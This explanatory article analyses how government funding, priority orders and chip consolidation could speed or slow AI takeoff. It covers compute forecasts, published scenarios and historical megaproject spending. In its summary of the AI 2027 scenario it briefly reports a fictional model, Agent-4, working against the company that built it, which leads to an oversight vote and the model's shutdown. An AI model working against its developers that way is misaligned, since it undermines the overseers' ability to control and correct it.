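# State mobilization and national AI projects: how government spending could change the speed of AI takeoff

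## How a government could speed up AI, and where spending enters takeoff models

State mobilization means a government using its money, legal powers or ownership of companies to direct a large share of national resources into artificial intelligence (AI). The most concentrated form is a national project, a single development effort that a government leads or controls and to which private laboratories contribute their resources. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a national project modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all cognitive work as well as a human professional. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) asks how much computing power the United States could put behind such a project. Government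 money also enters the main quantitative models of how fast AI will advance through computing power.

### Compute, effective compute and takeoff

Researchers measure computing power, or "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. They rate a chip by its operations per second and a training run, the long calculation that produces a model, by its total operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Berg and Ho estimate that xAI's Grok 3, released two years later, took around 4 × 10^26, nearly twenty times as many. The usual unit for stocks of hardware is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI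 updated in November 2026.

Forecasters express numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOMs are a factor of a hundred, and a doubling is about 0.3 OOMs. To multiply factors, you just add their OOMs. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, forecasts this way, with about half an OOM a year from more compute and another half from better algorithms.

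Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, because better algorithms let a developer do more with each operation. If a new technique reaches a given level of ability with half the operations, the same physical compute provides twice as much effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of what people call algorithmic progress is probably better training data, so "algorithmic efficiency" probably includes gains from data too.

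Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023, defines takeoff speed as the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable, and that organizations could rearrange their work within a year if they made it a priority. The definition is therefore based on what AI could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

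Davidson also measures the distance between the two marks in effective compute, as how much more it takes to train the 100% system than the 20% one. The best guess is 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. Takeoff time is roughly this distance divided by the growth rate of effective compute. At half an OOM a year, 4 OOMs take eight years, but the median takeoff time falls to about three years once Davidson accounts for AI contributing to its own development.

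Other forecasters measure takeoff between different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures from when AI can do all of a leading project's coding to when it far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. A "one-year takeoff" in that model therefore means something different from a one-year takeoff in Davidson's.

### What ten times the money buys

Davidson's account of effective compute rests on an identity:

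effective compute in the largest training run = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

If algorithmic efficiency is 2, hardware delivers 5 operations per dollar, and the budget is $100, the product is 1,000. Raising the budget to $1,000 raises the product to 10,000. Spending ten times as much adds one order of magnitude (OOM), whatever the other two numbers are, and a tenfold gain in algorithms or hardware has the same effect.

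How much time that OOM saves depends on how fast spending, chips and software are already advancing. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the cost of frontier training runs growing 3.5-fold a year (0.54 OOM) and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold (0.17 OOM). Together these come to about 0.7 OOM, which matches the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in training compute, although the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. For software, *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's personal best guess, not an official Epoch AI estimate, of a tenfold gain every year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

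At those rates, a sudden tenfold jump in spending equals about 22 months of ordinary growth in training budgets, or about 17 months of growth in physical training compute. It equals only seven months of growth in effective compute, because software progress alone raises effective compute tenfold each year. Across the 80% interval, the seven-month estimate ranges from five months to a year. The 22-month figure therefore overstates how far the spending would advance AI.

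The identity holds by definition, but changing one term can change another. For example, if a government's orders double the price of chips, FLOP per dollar halves, and ten times the spending buys only five times the compute, or 0.7 OOM more. Berg and Ho list such price effects among the difficulties that their estimate omits.

Gains from better algorithms can also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compares how much compute older and newer methods need to train small language models. Most individual improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and the gain did not grow with the size of the run. The exception was the move from LSTMs, the earlier standard design, to the Transformer, whose advantage widened as runs got bigger. Extrapolated to 2023 scales, that change and a later correction in how developers balance model size against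 data account for 88% of the efficiency gains the paper reconstructs, measured in orders of magnitude. If this is right, some apparent algorithmic progress comes from bigger budgets, which increase the gains from a few old ideas, so a jump in spending would also raise measured efficiency. I would treat this conclusion cautiously, because the experiments stop at around 10^18 operations and it concerns runs a hundred thousand times larger.

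Double counting is a related problem. The 2026 post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose chips sit idle more often after it expands its cluster, until engineers restore the old rate of use. An insider may count this fix as an algorithmic gain, while an outsider has already counted the new chips in full. Multiplying the two figures then counts the same improvement twice.

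After the identity, a forecast must still convert effective compute into the share of work that AI can do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) lists this conversion and the measurement of algorithmic progress as the two key uncertainties in forecasts of this kind.

Spending also enters takeoff models through research, but this takes longer to have an effect than buying chips, which matter as soon as they arrive. In Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Because these gains depend on cumulative spending, faster growth in annual spending raises them only gradually. If annual hardware research spending switches overnight from 5% growth to 17%, the cumulative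 total takes about eight years to grow faster than 10% a year.

Once AI does much of the research itself, the balance between money and software may shift again. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow by 6 orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates research inside an AI company. A tenfold budget increase would be small by comparison. But in some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the feedback loop dies out and further progress depends on more compute, so a state with spare chips would matter far more.

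### A higher level or a faster rate

A government can raise spending once or make it grow faster, and the two approaches soon lead to very different levels of spending. Suppose a leading project spends $1 billion on its largest run and doubles that every year. The table compares this trend with three alternatives, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Doubling every year | Tenfold jump in year 1, then doubling | Tenfold jump in year 1, then flat | Quadrupling every year |
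|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 80 | 20 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 160 | 20 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 320 | 20 | 1,024 |

The project that jumps and then doubles stays exactly one OOM ahead of the trend for all five years. Quadrupling starts with a lead of only 0.3 OOM, but that lead grows by another 0.3 OOM every year. It overtakes the jump in year four and ends 1.5 OOMs above the trend. By then a single run costs a trillion dollars, which shows why such growth rates do not last. Advocates of a crash program tend to forget the case of a flat budget, which by year five has fallen behind the project without government involvement.

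A jump in compute before AI reaches the 20% mark brings forward both the start and the end of takeoff, and may leave its length about the same. To shorten takeoff, the extra compute has to arrive between the 20% mark and the end of takeoff.

### Four ways to enlarge the leading project

Davidson splits the dollar term into world spending on compute and the fraction of the world's compute that goes to the largest training run. A state can change either. Suppose the world has 100 chips. Five rival labs hold 10 each, other users hold the remaining 50, and factories make 20 more a year.

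The state could give one lab the money to buy all 20 new chips, bringing that lab's total to 30. If the factories were already running at full capacity, the lab would only be outbidding other buyers, and the world would still end the year with 120 chips. The world total rises only if higher prices lead manufacturers to produce more. Public money also doesn't add to total spending if it replaces what investors would have put in, and investors are already putting in a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

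A government can take priority over other buyers. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law, lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. The chosen lab gets the 20 chips without a bidding war, but the world total is still 120. Priority orders redistribute compute, though they can help add more when the government applies them to a bottleneck. Berg and Ho suggest using the act to speed up orders for gas-fired power generation, since a large cluster cannot run without power.

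A government can pool the compute that rival labs own. Merging five labs with 10 chips each would immediately take the leading project from 10 chips to 50, without adding to the world's total. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation in the United States would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, about a year's worth of scaling at recent rates. This is a one-time jump in the level of compute, because the same labs can't be merged twice.

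A government can also expand physical production by building new chip factories, power plants and data centers. A second set of factories would add 20 chips a year that would not otherwise exist. Expansion is the surest way to increase the world's compute, but it is slow. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and Davidson warns in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that the complexity of the chip supply chain makes it hard to raise output quickly. Davidson guessed that world spending on compute would double every three years once governments and companies recognized AI's potential. He based this partly on the record of wartime munitions. Market spending has since grown faster than that without a war. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, which implies, after allowing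 for better chips, that spending doubles in about 16 months.

Reallocating existing compute is faster than producing more, but the supply is limited. A project that already holds half the world's chips can gain only one more doubling by taking the other half. In 2023, Davidson estimated that the largest training run could increase its share of world compute by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, and expected that room to shrink to 1 or 2 by 2030. A rapid rise in that share plays a central part in Davidson's scenarios where takeoff lasts less than a year. It would also take chips away from rivals' research and ordinary AI services. Davidson's measure of takeoff requires enough compute to run the finished systems as well as to train them, although the compute needed to run them rarely limited automation in the simulations.

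### Funding, directing and owning

A government can fund AI through grants, loans or contracts while leaving most decisions to the company. It can also direct companies by giving orders, with or without payment, or own part or all of a company. People use "nationalization" for all of this, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word obscures the real questions of who has access to the systems and who decides on their release. The article describes a continuum from reporting rules to formal seizure. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, directed developers under the Defense Production Act to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. This gave the government information but didn't produce any chips. Direction can also slow AI down, as when the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable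 5 model in 2026.

A government can turn funding into ownership with little new money. In August 2025 the US government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, points out that much of this sum was grants already promised to Intel under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip factories, so Intel gained less new capital than the figure suggests. In June 2026 President Trump floated a partnership between the government and AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*.

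A stake of that kind would not by itself change any term of the identity. In the discussion under the 2024 essay *Soft Nationalization*, one of its writers noted that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. If a government owned a tenth of the shares in each of five labs, each lab would still train its own model on its own chips. To pool the chips, the government would need the power to decide where they go, which it could have without owning any shares.

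## What governments do in the published scenarios

In two widely read forecasts, governments play a large part in building advanced AI, but the forecasts differ on who pays. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that Congress would put trillions of dollars into a government-led effort. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, private investors finance the American build-up. The government contributes security and, in one of the two endings, forces rival companies to give up their chips.

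### The trillion-dollar cluster

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner projects that training compute will keep growing by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year through the end of the decade. At that rate, the largest cluster (the group of chips that trains a single model) grows tenfold every two years. The table's last column gives his separate estimate of total AI investment worldwide, which he expects to double every year. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

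| Year | Largest cluster, in H100-equivalents | Cost of that cluster | Power | World AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion |

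Aschenbrenner's calculations are rough. An H100 costs about $25,000 and chips make up about half the cost of a cluster, so a cluster of 10,000 costs about $500 million. The 2030 cluster, ten thousand times as large, would cost $5 trillion at the same prices. He reduces this to about $1 trillion by assuming that computing power per dollar improves by 35% a year. He also assumes that each H100-equivalent needs one kilowatt, so the 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of the electricity the US currently produces.

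He expects companies to pay for nearly all of this out of AI revenue and borrowing. OpenAI's revenue had doubled in six months, to an annual rate of $2 billion in February 2024. If that pace continued, a large technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, and the biggest companies would each be willing to invest hundreds of billions. Even in 2024, he wrote, electricity for training clusters was harder to find than money. In this chapter, he mostly wants the government to deregulate. He blames permitting rules, utility regulation and climate commitments for the shortage of power, and thinks natural gas could fill the gap quickly. He mentions a "national consortium" only as a possibility for the 100 GW cluster.

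Aschenbrenner also thinks AGI will probably need a cluster of about $100 billion or less, which companies could afford by around 2028 on the trend he projects. His forecast of AGI therefore doesn't depend on public money, although his forecast of what happens after AGI might.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

In a later chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and power. He thinks the mood in Washington will turn somber around 2026 or 2027, as AI starts to automate software engineering and officials see frightening demonstrations, such as a model helping novices make biological weapons. A government project gets under way between late 2026 and 2028, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He imagines a joint venture between the government, the labs and the large cloud companies,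 which need not involve formal nationalization. The companies' relationship with the Defense Department might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

He expects this mainly because of espionage, and a shortage of private capital has little to do with it. He believes that no private company can protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and that discovering Chinese spies in the labs is fairly likely to help trigger the project. He also thinks that officials will refuse to let a chief executive control what amounts to a decisive weapon, and that competing companies will find it hard to slow down together when a model looks unsafe.

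Aschenbrenner supports his prediction of a sudden turn with two precedents. In early 2020 American officials were still dismissing Covid, yet within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The government moved much more slowly on the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received just $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. If the bomb is the better precedent, a government that first took notice in early 2027 would not begin a full-scale effort until 2029.

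In the first of the two chapters, companies are already on course to build a trillion-dollar cluster by about 2030. In the second, the government project builds one in record time. The project therefore speeds up AI progress only to the extent that it finishes the cluster sooner than companies would. Finishing it in 2028 would put the project up to one order of magnitude above the trend in Aschenbrenner's table, but he gives no completion date.

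### From forecast to proposal

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a national project that it compared to the Manhattan Project. It wanted the executive branch to have funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for a US defense order, which would have moved these companies to the front of the queue for supplies. The Commission did not propose merging the labs or say how much the government should spend.

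Other writers consider what might go wrong with such a project. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI warns that American data centers rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which an adversary could compromise. To address this, a government project might have to find new suppliers before it could expand, so the security concerns that justify the project could also slow it down. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes seven precautions in case the US government centralizes AI development. It assumes that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than leaving AI to the companies would. It takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable.

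### China nationalizes, America holds back

In AI 2027, China's government acts first, when the General Secretary begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026 despite his earlier distrust of software companies. China then has about 12% of the world's AI compute, because export controls keep it from legally buying the best chips and its own chips are about three years behind. Its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the fictional American leader, OpenBrain. Chinese companies start sharing information immediately, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent that pools their algorithms, data and chips. The state builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80% of China's new AI chips.

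According to footnotes in "AI 2027", China has 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. By February 2027 its Centralized Development Zone holds 2 million, or 40% of the national total, and draws 2 GW. By August it holds 5 million, or 60%. Nationalization concentrates China's chips but doesn't help the country catch up in total compute. China's share of world compute falls to 10%, and DeepCent advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of compute, even after stealing one of OpenBrain's models.

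The American government has no comparable plan. In late 2026 the Defense Department expands its contracts with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, and gives the work the same DX rating that the Commission recommended. According to the footnotes, this is just one possible way to finance such a collaboration. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a model called Agent-2, which can triple the pace of the company's algorithmic research and is nearly as good at hacking as the best humans. A staffer prepares a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. Advisers from the technology industry tell the president that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he decides against it, only adding security requirements to OpenBrain's contract.

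China then steals Agent-2. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, and over the following months it requires security clearances, wiretaps employees and tightens export controls on chips. By August AI does most of the AI research, and officials draw up contingency plans in case the American lead is in danger. Under one plan, the government would use the Defense Production Act to transfer the trailing companies' data centers to OpenBrain. Under another, the Pentagon would prepare attacks on Chinese data centers. Diplomats also consider an arms control treaty. In October someone leaks a memo describing evidence that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The government then puts its own officials on an Oversight Committee that helps manage OpenBrain.

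Up to this point, the US government has not given OpenBrain any extra chips. AI 2027 puts global AI capital expenditure at $1 trillion in 2026, and OpenBrain's part of it at $200 billion. Both figures are defined as the cost of the computing hardware in operation, so they appear to cover several years of purchases and are hard to compare with Aschenbrenner's $500 billion, which is for a single year. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on compute alone, and outside investors presumably cover the shortfall. AI hardware worldwide needs 38 GW of power, including 33 GW in the United States, or about 2.5% of the country's generating capacity.

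### The two endings

The story splits when the Oversight Committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending it votes 6–4 to continue, and the government mostly defers to OpenBrain and, increasingly, to the AI. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president turns them down because America is winning. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December 2027, nine months after coding was automated. The state pays for none of the compute used during this takeoff. Its biggest contribution comes in 2028, when both countries create special economic zones where AI plans the construction of factories and the government waives the usual rules. Wall Street still supplies the trillions of dollars.

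In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain later shuts down Agent-4, which had sped up its research 70-fold, and builds a safer model that manages only a 20-fold speedup, so DeepCent closes the gap. To restore the lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The heads of those companies get seats on the committee alongside government officials and the president. According to AI 2027, this works because the companies cooperate by not suing and by accepting token payments for their chips.

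Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 in this ending, four months later than in the other one, so the American government's most forceful action in either ending accompanies a longer takeoff. The delay came from OpenBrain going back to a safer model, and the extra chips made up for some of the lost time. Without them, the project would presumably have taken even longer or fallen behind China.

Even in this ending, the government reallocates chips that private companies had already bought. Later, with help from government backing, OpenBrain uses its own shares, by then worth $10 trillion, to buy car factories and convert them to make robots. The Pentagon gets priority access to the robots, but the purchase is private.

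### Governments that slow AI down

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, published a very different scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both scenarios, as wanting development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

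Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote AI 2027, explains how Plan A would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They then locate existing chips through customer records and the high power demand of large data centers, and move them to licensed sites that inspectors from the other country can audit. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would find 98.5% of all chips. A government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself.

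Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models and could still sell them, but the US and China would cap what the models can do. Both countries would raise the cap at the same rate until the mid-2030s, when progress would pause at the level of the best human experts. The two governments would slow takeoff by controlling where chips go, without buying or merging the companies.

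Plan A is weaker evidence about what governments will do. Kokotajlo told the legal publication Lawfare that the scenario more or less assumes that the US government follows its authors' advice. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement found it strange that the scenario doesn't include the US government taking over the AI companies. The reader argued that if voters distrust the companies and candidates compete to offer dramatic solutions, a takeover is the simplest promise to make. The objection seems fair, since the scenario itself has presidential candidates trying out increasingly dramatic ideas.

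### The forecasts for 2026 and what happened

Aschenbrenner's projected trend in cluster size has held up well. He projected a cluster of a million H100-equivalents for 2026, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has 1.5 million. Chips have also become more productive than he assumed. Using newer data, Berg and Ho found that a data center of the size expected for about 2028 could train a model roughly an order of magnitude larger than he had estimated.

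Aschenbrenner was right that electricity would be the main constraint, but too optimistic about how easily gas would solve it. He thought efficient gas plants could be built in about two years. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that delivery times for the largest gas turbines have reached six years and that manufacturers have sold out their production through 2027. A government that appropriated trillions now would join the same queue, although it could use priority orders to move up.

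AI revenue grew more slowly than Leopold Aschenbrenner expected. *How did Leo do*, an evaluation from March 2026, treats this as his clearest miss. He had forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate at the time of the evaluation was $60 billion. In *AI 2027*, the leading company reaches an annual rate of $55 billion by the end of 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that OpenAI had ended 2025 at about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. One of the graders later wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the predictions.

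Spending on compute is also close to the scenario. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, which is about what OpenBrain spends on compute that year. So far, private money has been enough to keep a leading company on the path that AI 2027 laid out, without Congress having to intervene.

The political events are harder to match. DeepSeek and Alibaba still develop competing models, whereas in AI 2027 China's leading developers are by now sharing model weights (the trained models themselves) and dividing tasks among their data centers. In the scenario, the Pentagon draws closer to the leading American company in late 2026. In March the Pentagon did nearly the opposite when it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American AI company to receive that designation, according to TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization*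 (2026). Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, credits AI 2027 with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", the Anthropic model to which the government restricted access. That is generous, because in the scenario the White House and OpenBrain remain partners until October 2027. But AI 2027 did anticipate that Washington would try to control a leading developer before funding one.

The race between American companies is also closer than in AI 2027, which gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. The AI Futures Project put the real gap at zero to two months in early 2026. A president who wanted to concentrate the country's chips in one company would have no obvious choice, and the companies that lost out would have more reason to resist.

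AI 2027 predicted that nationalization would begin in China in mid-2026, and it did not. The dates that AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* give for the main American decisions have not yet passed. A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, from June 2026, found growing national security involvement but no formal government project. Aschenbrenner's forecast for one runs through 2028. The AI 2027 team estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. If the timing of political decisions depends on AI capabilities, that pace would delay the president's decision on nationalization from February 2027 to about February 2028. The estimate covers only 2025, though, and AI has advanced quickly since, so the decision could come sooner.

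## War and megaproject spending as shares of GDP

Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend trillions of dollars on AI, far more than the United States spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings, even after allowing for the growth of the economy. Forecasters usually compare programs from different eras as shares of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the federal debt reached $32.2 trillion at the end of September 2026, or 100.03% of GDP for the fiscal year. GDP was therefore also about $32.2 trillion, and 1% of it is about $322 billion.

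The GDP figure depends slightly on the period used. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Surpasses Size of the Economy* (2026) gives a GDP of $31.22 trillion for the year to March 2026, about 3% less.

### The benchmarks

The table shows each program's share of GDP in its most expensive year and what that share would come to in 2026. The "total" column adds up the shares for every year of the program, so a program that took 1% of GDP for five years would have a total of 5%.

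| Program | Years | Peak-year share of GDP | Same share in 2026 | Total, as % of one year's GDP | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defense, Second World War | 1942–45 | 37.8% (1944) | $12.2 trillion | about 130% | Federal government, through taxes and borrowing |
| US railroads | peak in 1870 | 6.0% | $1.9 trillion | – | Private investors, helped by public land grants |
| British railways | 1841–50 | about 4% (average) | $1.3 trillion | about 40% | Private investors |
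| US highways, including interstates | peak in 1964 | 2.0% (probably all roads) | $640 billion | – | Federal and state governments, largely from fuel taxes |
| US telecom boom | 1996–2001 | 1.2% (2000) | $390 billion | 7% at most | Private investors |
| All of NASA | 1960–73 | 0.8% (1966) | $260 billion | about 6% | Federal government |
| Apollo alone | 1960–73 | 0.4% (1966) | $130 billion | 2–3% | Federal government |
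| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | 0.4% | $130 billion | about 1% | Federal government |

The peak shares for the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The figures for the war and for the American railroads, highways and telecoms are rougher and come from *Just how much are we spending on AI?* by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz. Aschenbrenner cites the British railway figure in *Situational Awareness*.

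Spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo peaked at the same share of GDP, but Apollo lasted nearly three times as long and cost two to three times as much relative to the economy. Private investors put a larger share of GDP into railways, and even into telecoms, than the government put into either project.

### Why published figures differ

The Congressional Research Service puts Manhattan Project spending at 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year. Tunguz puts it at 0.9% and also describes this as peak single-year spending, but judging by his other numbers, it appears to cover the whole project. He lists the project at $36 billion in 2025 dollars. Elsewhere he converts $63 billion of wartime defense spending into $1,152 billion, a factor of about 18. Dividing $36 billion by 18 gives $2 billion, roughly what the project cost from start to finish.

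You can reproduce both shares from a third figure. Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost* puts the total at $1.889 billion, or 0.18% of all US GDP from 1942 to 1946. The rest is arithmetic:

- GDP over the five years: $1.889 billion ÷ 0.0018 ≈ $1,050 billion, or $210 billion a year
- Whole project as a share of one average year: $1.889 billion ÷ $210 billion ≈ 0.9%
- Spending in the most expensive year: 0.4% × $210 billion ≈ $840 million

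The 0.9% figure is therefore five years of spending divided by one year of output. It fairly measures the project's total burden, but a forecaster who treats it as an annual rate gets $290 billion a year at 2026 GDP instead of the correct $130 billion or so.

The project's cost and timing are also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service uses a total of $2.2 billion, which would raise the 0.9% to slightly over 1%. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* includes research from 1940 to 1942 but leaves out the cost of modifying 46 B-29 bombers for the mission. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out that nobody has fully separated American spending on nuclear weapons from other military spending.

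The Congressional Research Service dates the peak of Manhattan Project spending to 1946, which is probably a mistake. A chart from the project's official history, reproduced in the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, shows monthly spending peaking around 1944 and dropping rapidly after the fall of 1945. The figure of 0.4% of GDP is still plausible, since $840 million is a reasonable annual peak for a five-year project that cost about $2 billion.

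Estimates of Apollo's share of GDP differ mainly in whether they count the program alone or all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service counts $3.0 billion for the program in 1966, which was 2.2% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. According to CBS News' *Apollo 11*, NASA as a whole took about 4.4% of the federal budget that year, twice Apollo's share, which implies about 0.8% of GDP. Berg and Ho use this larger figure in their estimate of an AI project's budget. Tunguz's 0.7% for "Apollo" probably also covers all of NASA, because his $59 billion in 2025 dollars is about $6 billion in 1966 dollars, twice the amount for the program alone.

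Even the figure for all of NASA varies by source. The Congressional Research Service puts the agency's 1966 funding at $4.5 billion, or only 0.6% of GDP. This figure may be lower because it leaves out some salaries and facilities. In The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, ground facilities, salaries and overhead make up $5.2 billion of Apollo's $25.8 billion total. The Congressional Research Service's total for Apollo is $19.4 billion.

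Estimates also differ because writers convert historical spending into current dollars in different ways. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* uses two methods. Adjusting for inflation, which estimates what the same purchases would cost today, puts Apollo at $264 billion in 2019 dollars. Taking an equal share of GDP gives $641 billion, or about 3% of the American economy in 2019. The gap is much wider for the Manhattan Project, which comes to $36 billion by the first method and about $290 billion by the second. The second method is better for estimating how much a country might devote to AI, because the American economy has grown much faster than prices.

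Tunguz's estimate that defense spending reached 37.8% of GDP in 1944 is about right, but both of his inputs look too low. He divides $63 billion of defense spending by a GDP of $175 billion, which gives 36% rather than the 37.8% he reports. Federal budget records show defense spending of about $79 billion in fiscal 1944, and dividing that by a GDP of about $210 billion gives nearly 38%.

His highway figure of 2.0% of GDP is harder to defend. It implies about $14 billion in 1964, more than four times Apollo's peak annual cost and about a tenth of the federal budget in the mid-1960s. The figure probably covers road spending by every level of government, so the interstates alone would have cost much less.

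### Did these projects reach the limit of what the country would pay?

Forecasters use these shares as evidence of how much a country is willing to spend on a project it considers vital. But engineering requirements determined the cost of both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and neither seems to have run into a funding limit during the work.

The Manhattan Project's managers first expected to spend about $148 million between 1942 and 1944, but the government eventually paid about fifteen times that. At its peak, the project took 0.4% of GDP while defense as a whole took nearly 38%, so the project accounted for roughly $1 in every $90 of military spending. The War Department could probably have found the money even if the bomb had cost twice as much. The Planetary Society notes that Apollo's managers also had the money they needed when they needed it. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three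 years before the first landing, and then fell as the work moved from development to operations.

The Manhattan Project is also poor evidence of what voters or legislators will accept, because hardly any of them knew about it. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check while "completely in the dark" about the project. A government could hide 1% of its budget during a world war, but an AI project of the same relative size would need $130 billion a year and several enormous data centers, and would be much harder to hide in peacetime.

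People who compare AI with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program have picked two famous successes. The Congressional Research Service also considers a less flattering case, the energy research that the government funded after the oil shocks of the 1970s. President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", yet spending on this research peaked at 0.1% of GDP in 1980 and fell steadily once oil became cheaper. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which the government created to back projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986. The goals of energy research were diffuse, and its products had to compete in a market. An AI project might resemble the Manhattan Project if officials settled on a single goal and believed that a rival was close to reaching it, but the energy program would be the better comparison if they mainly wanted economic growth.

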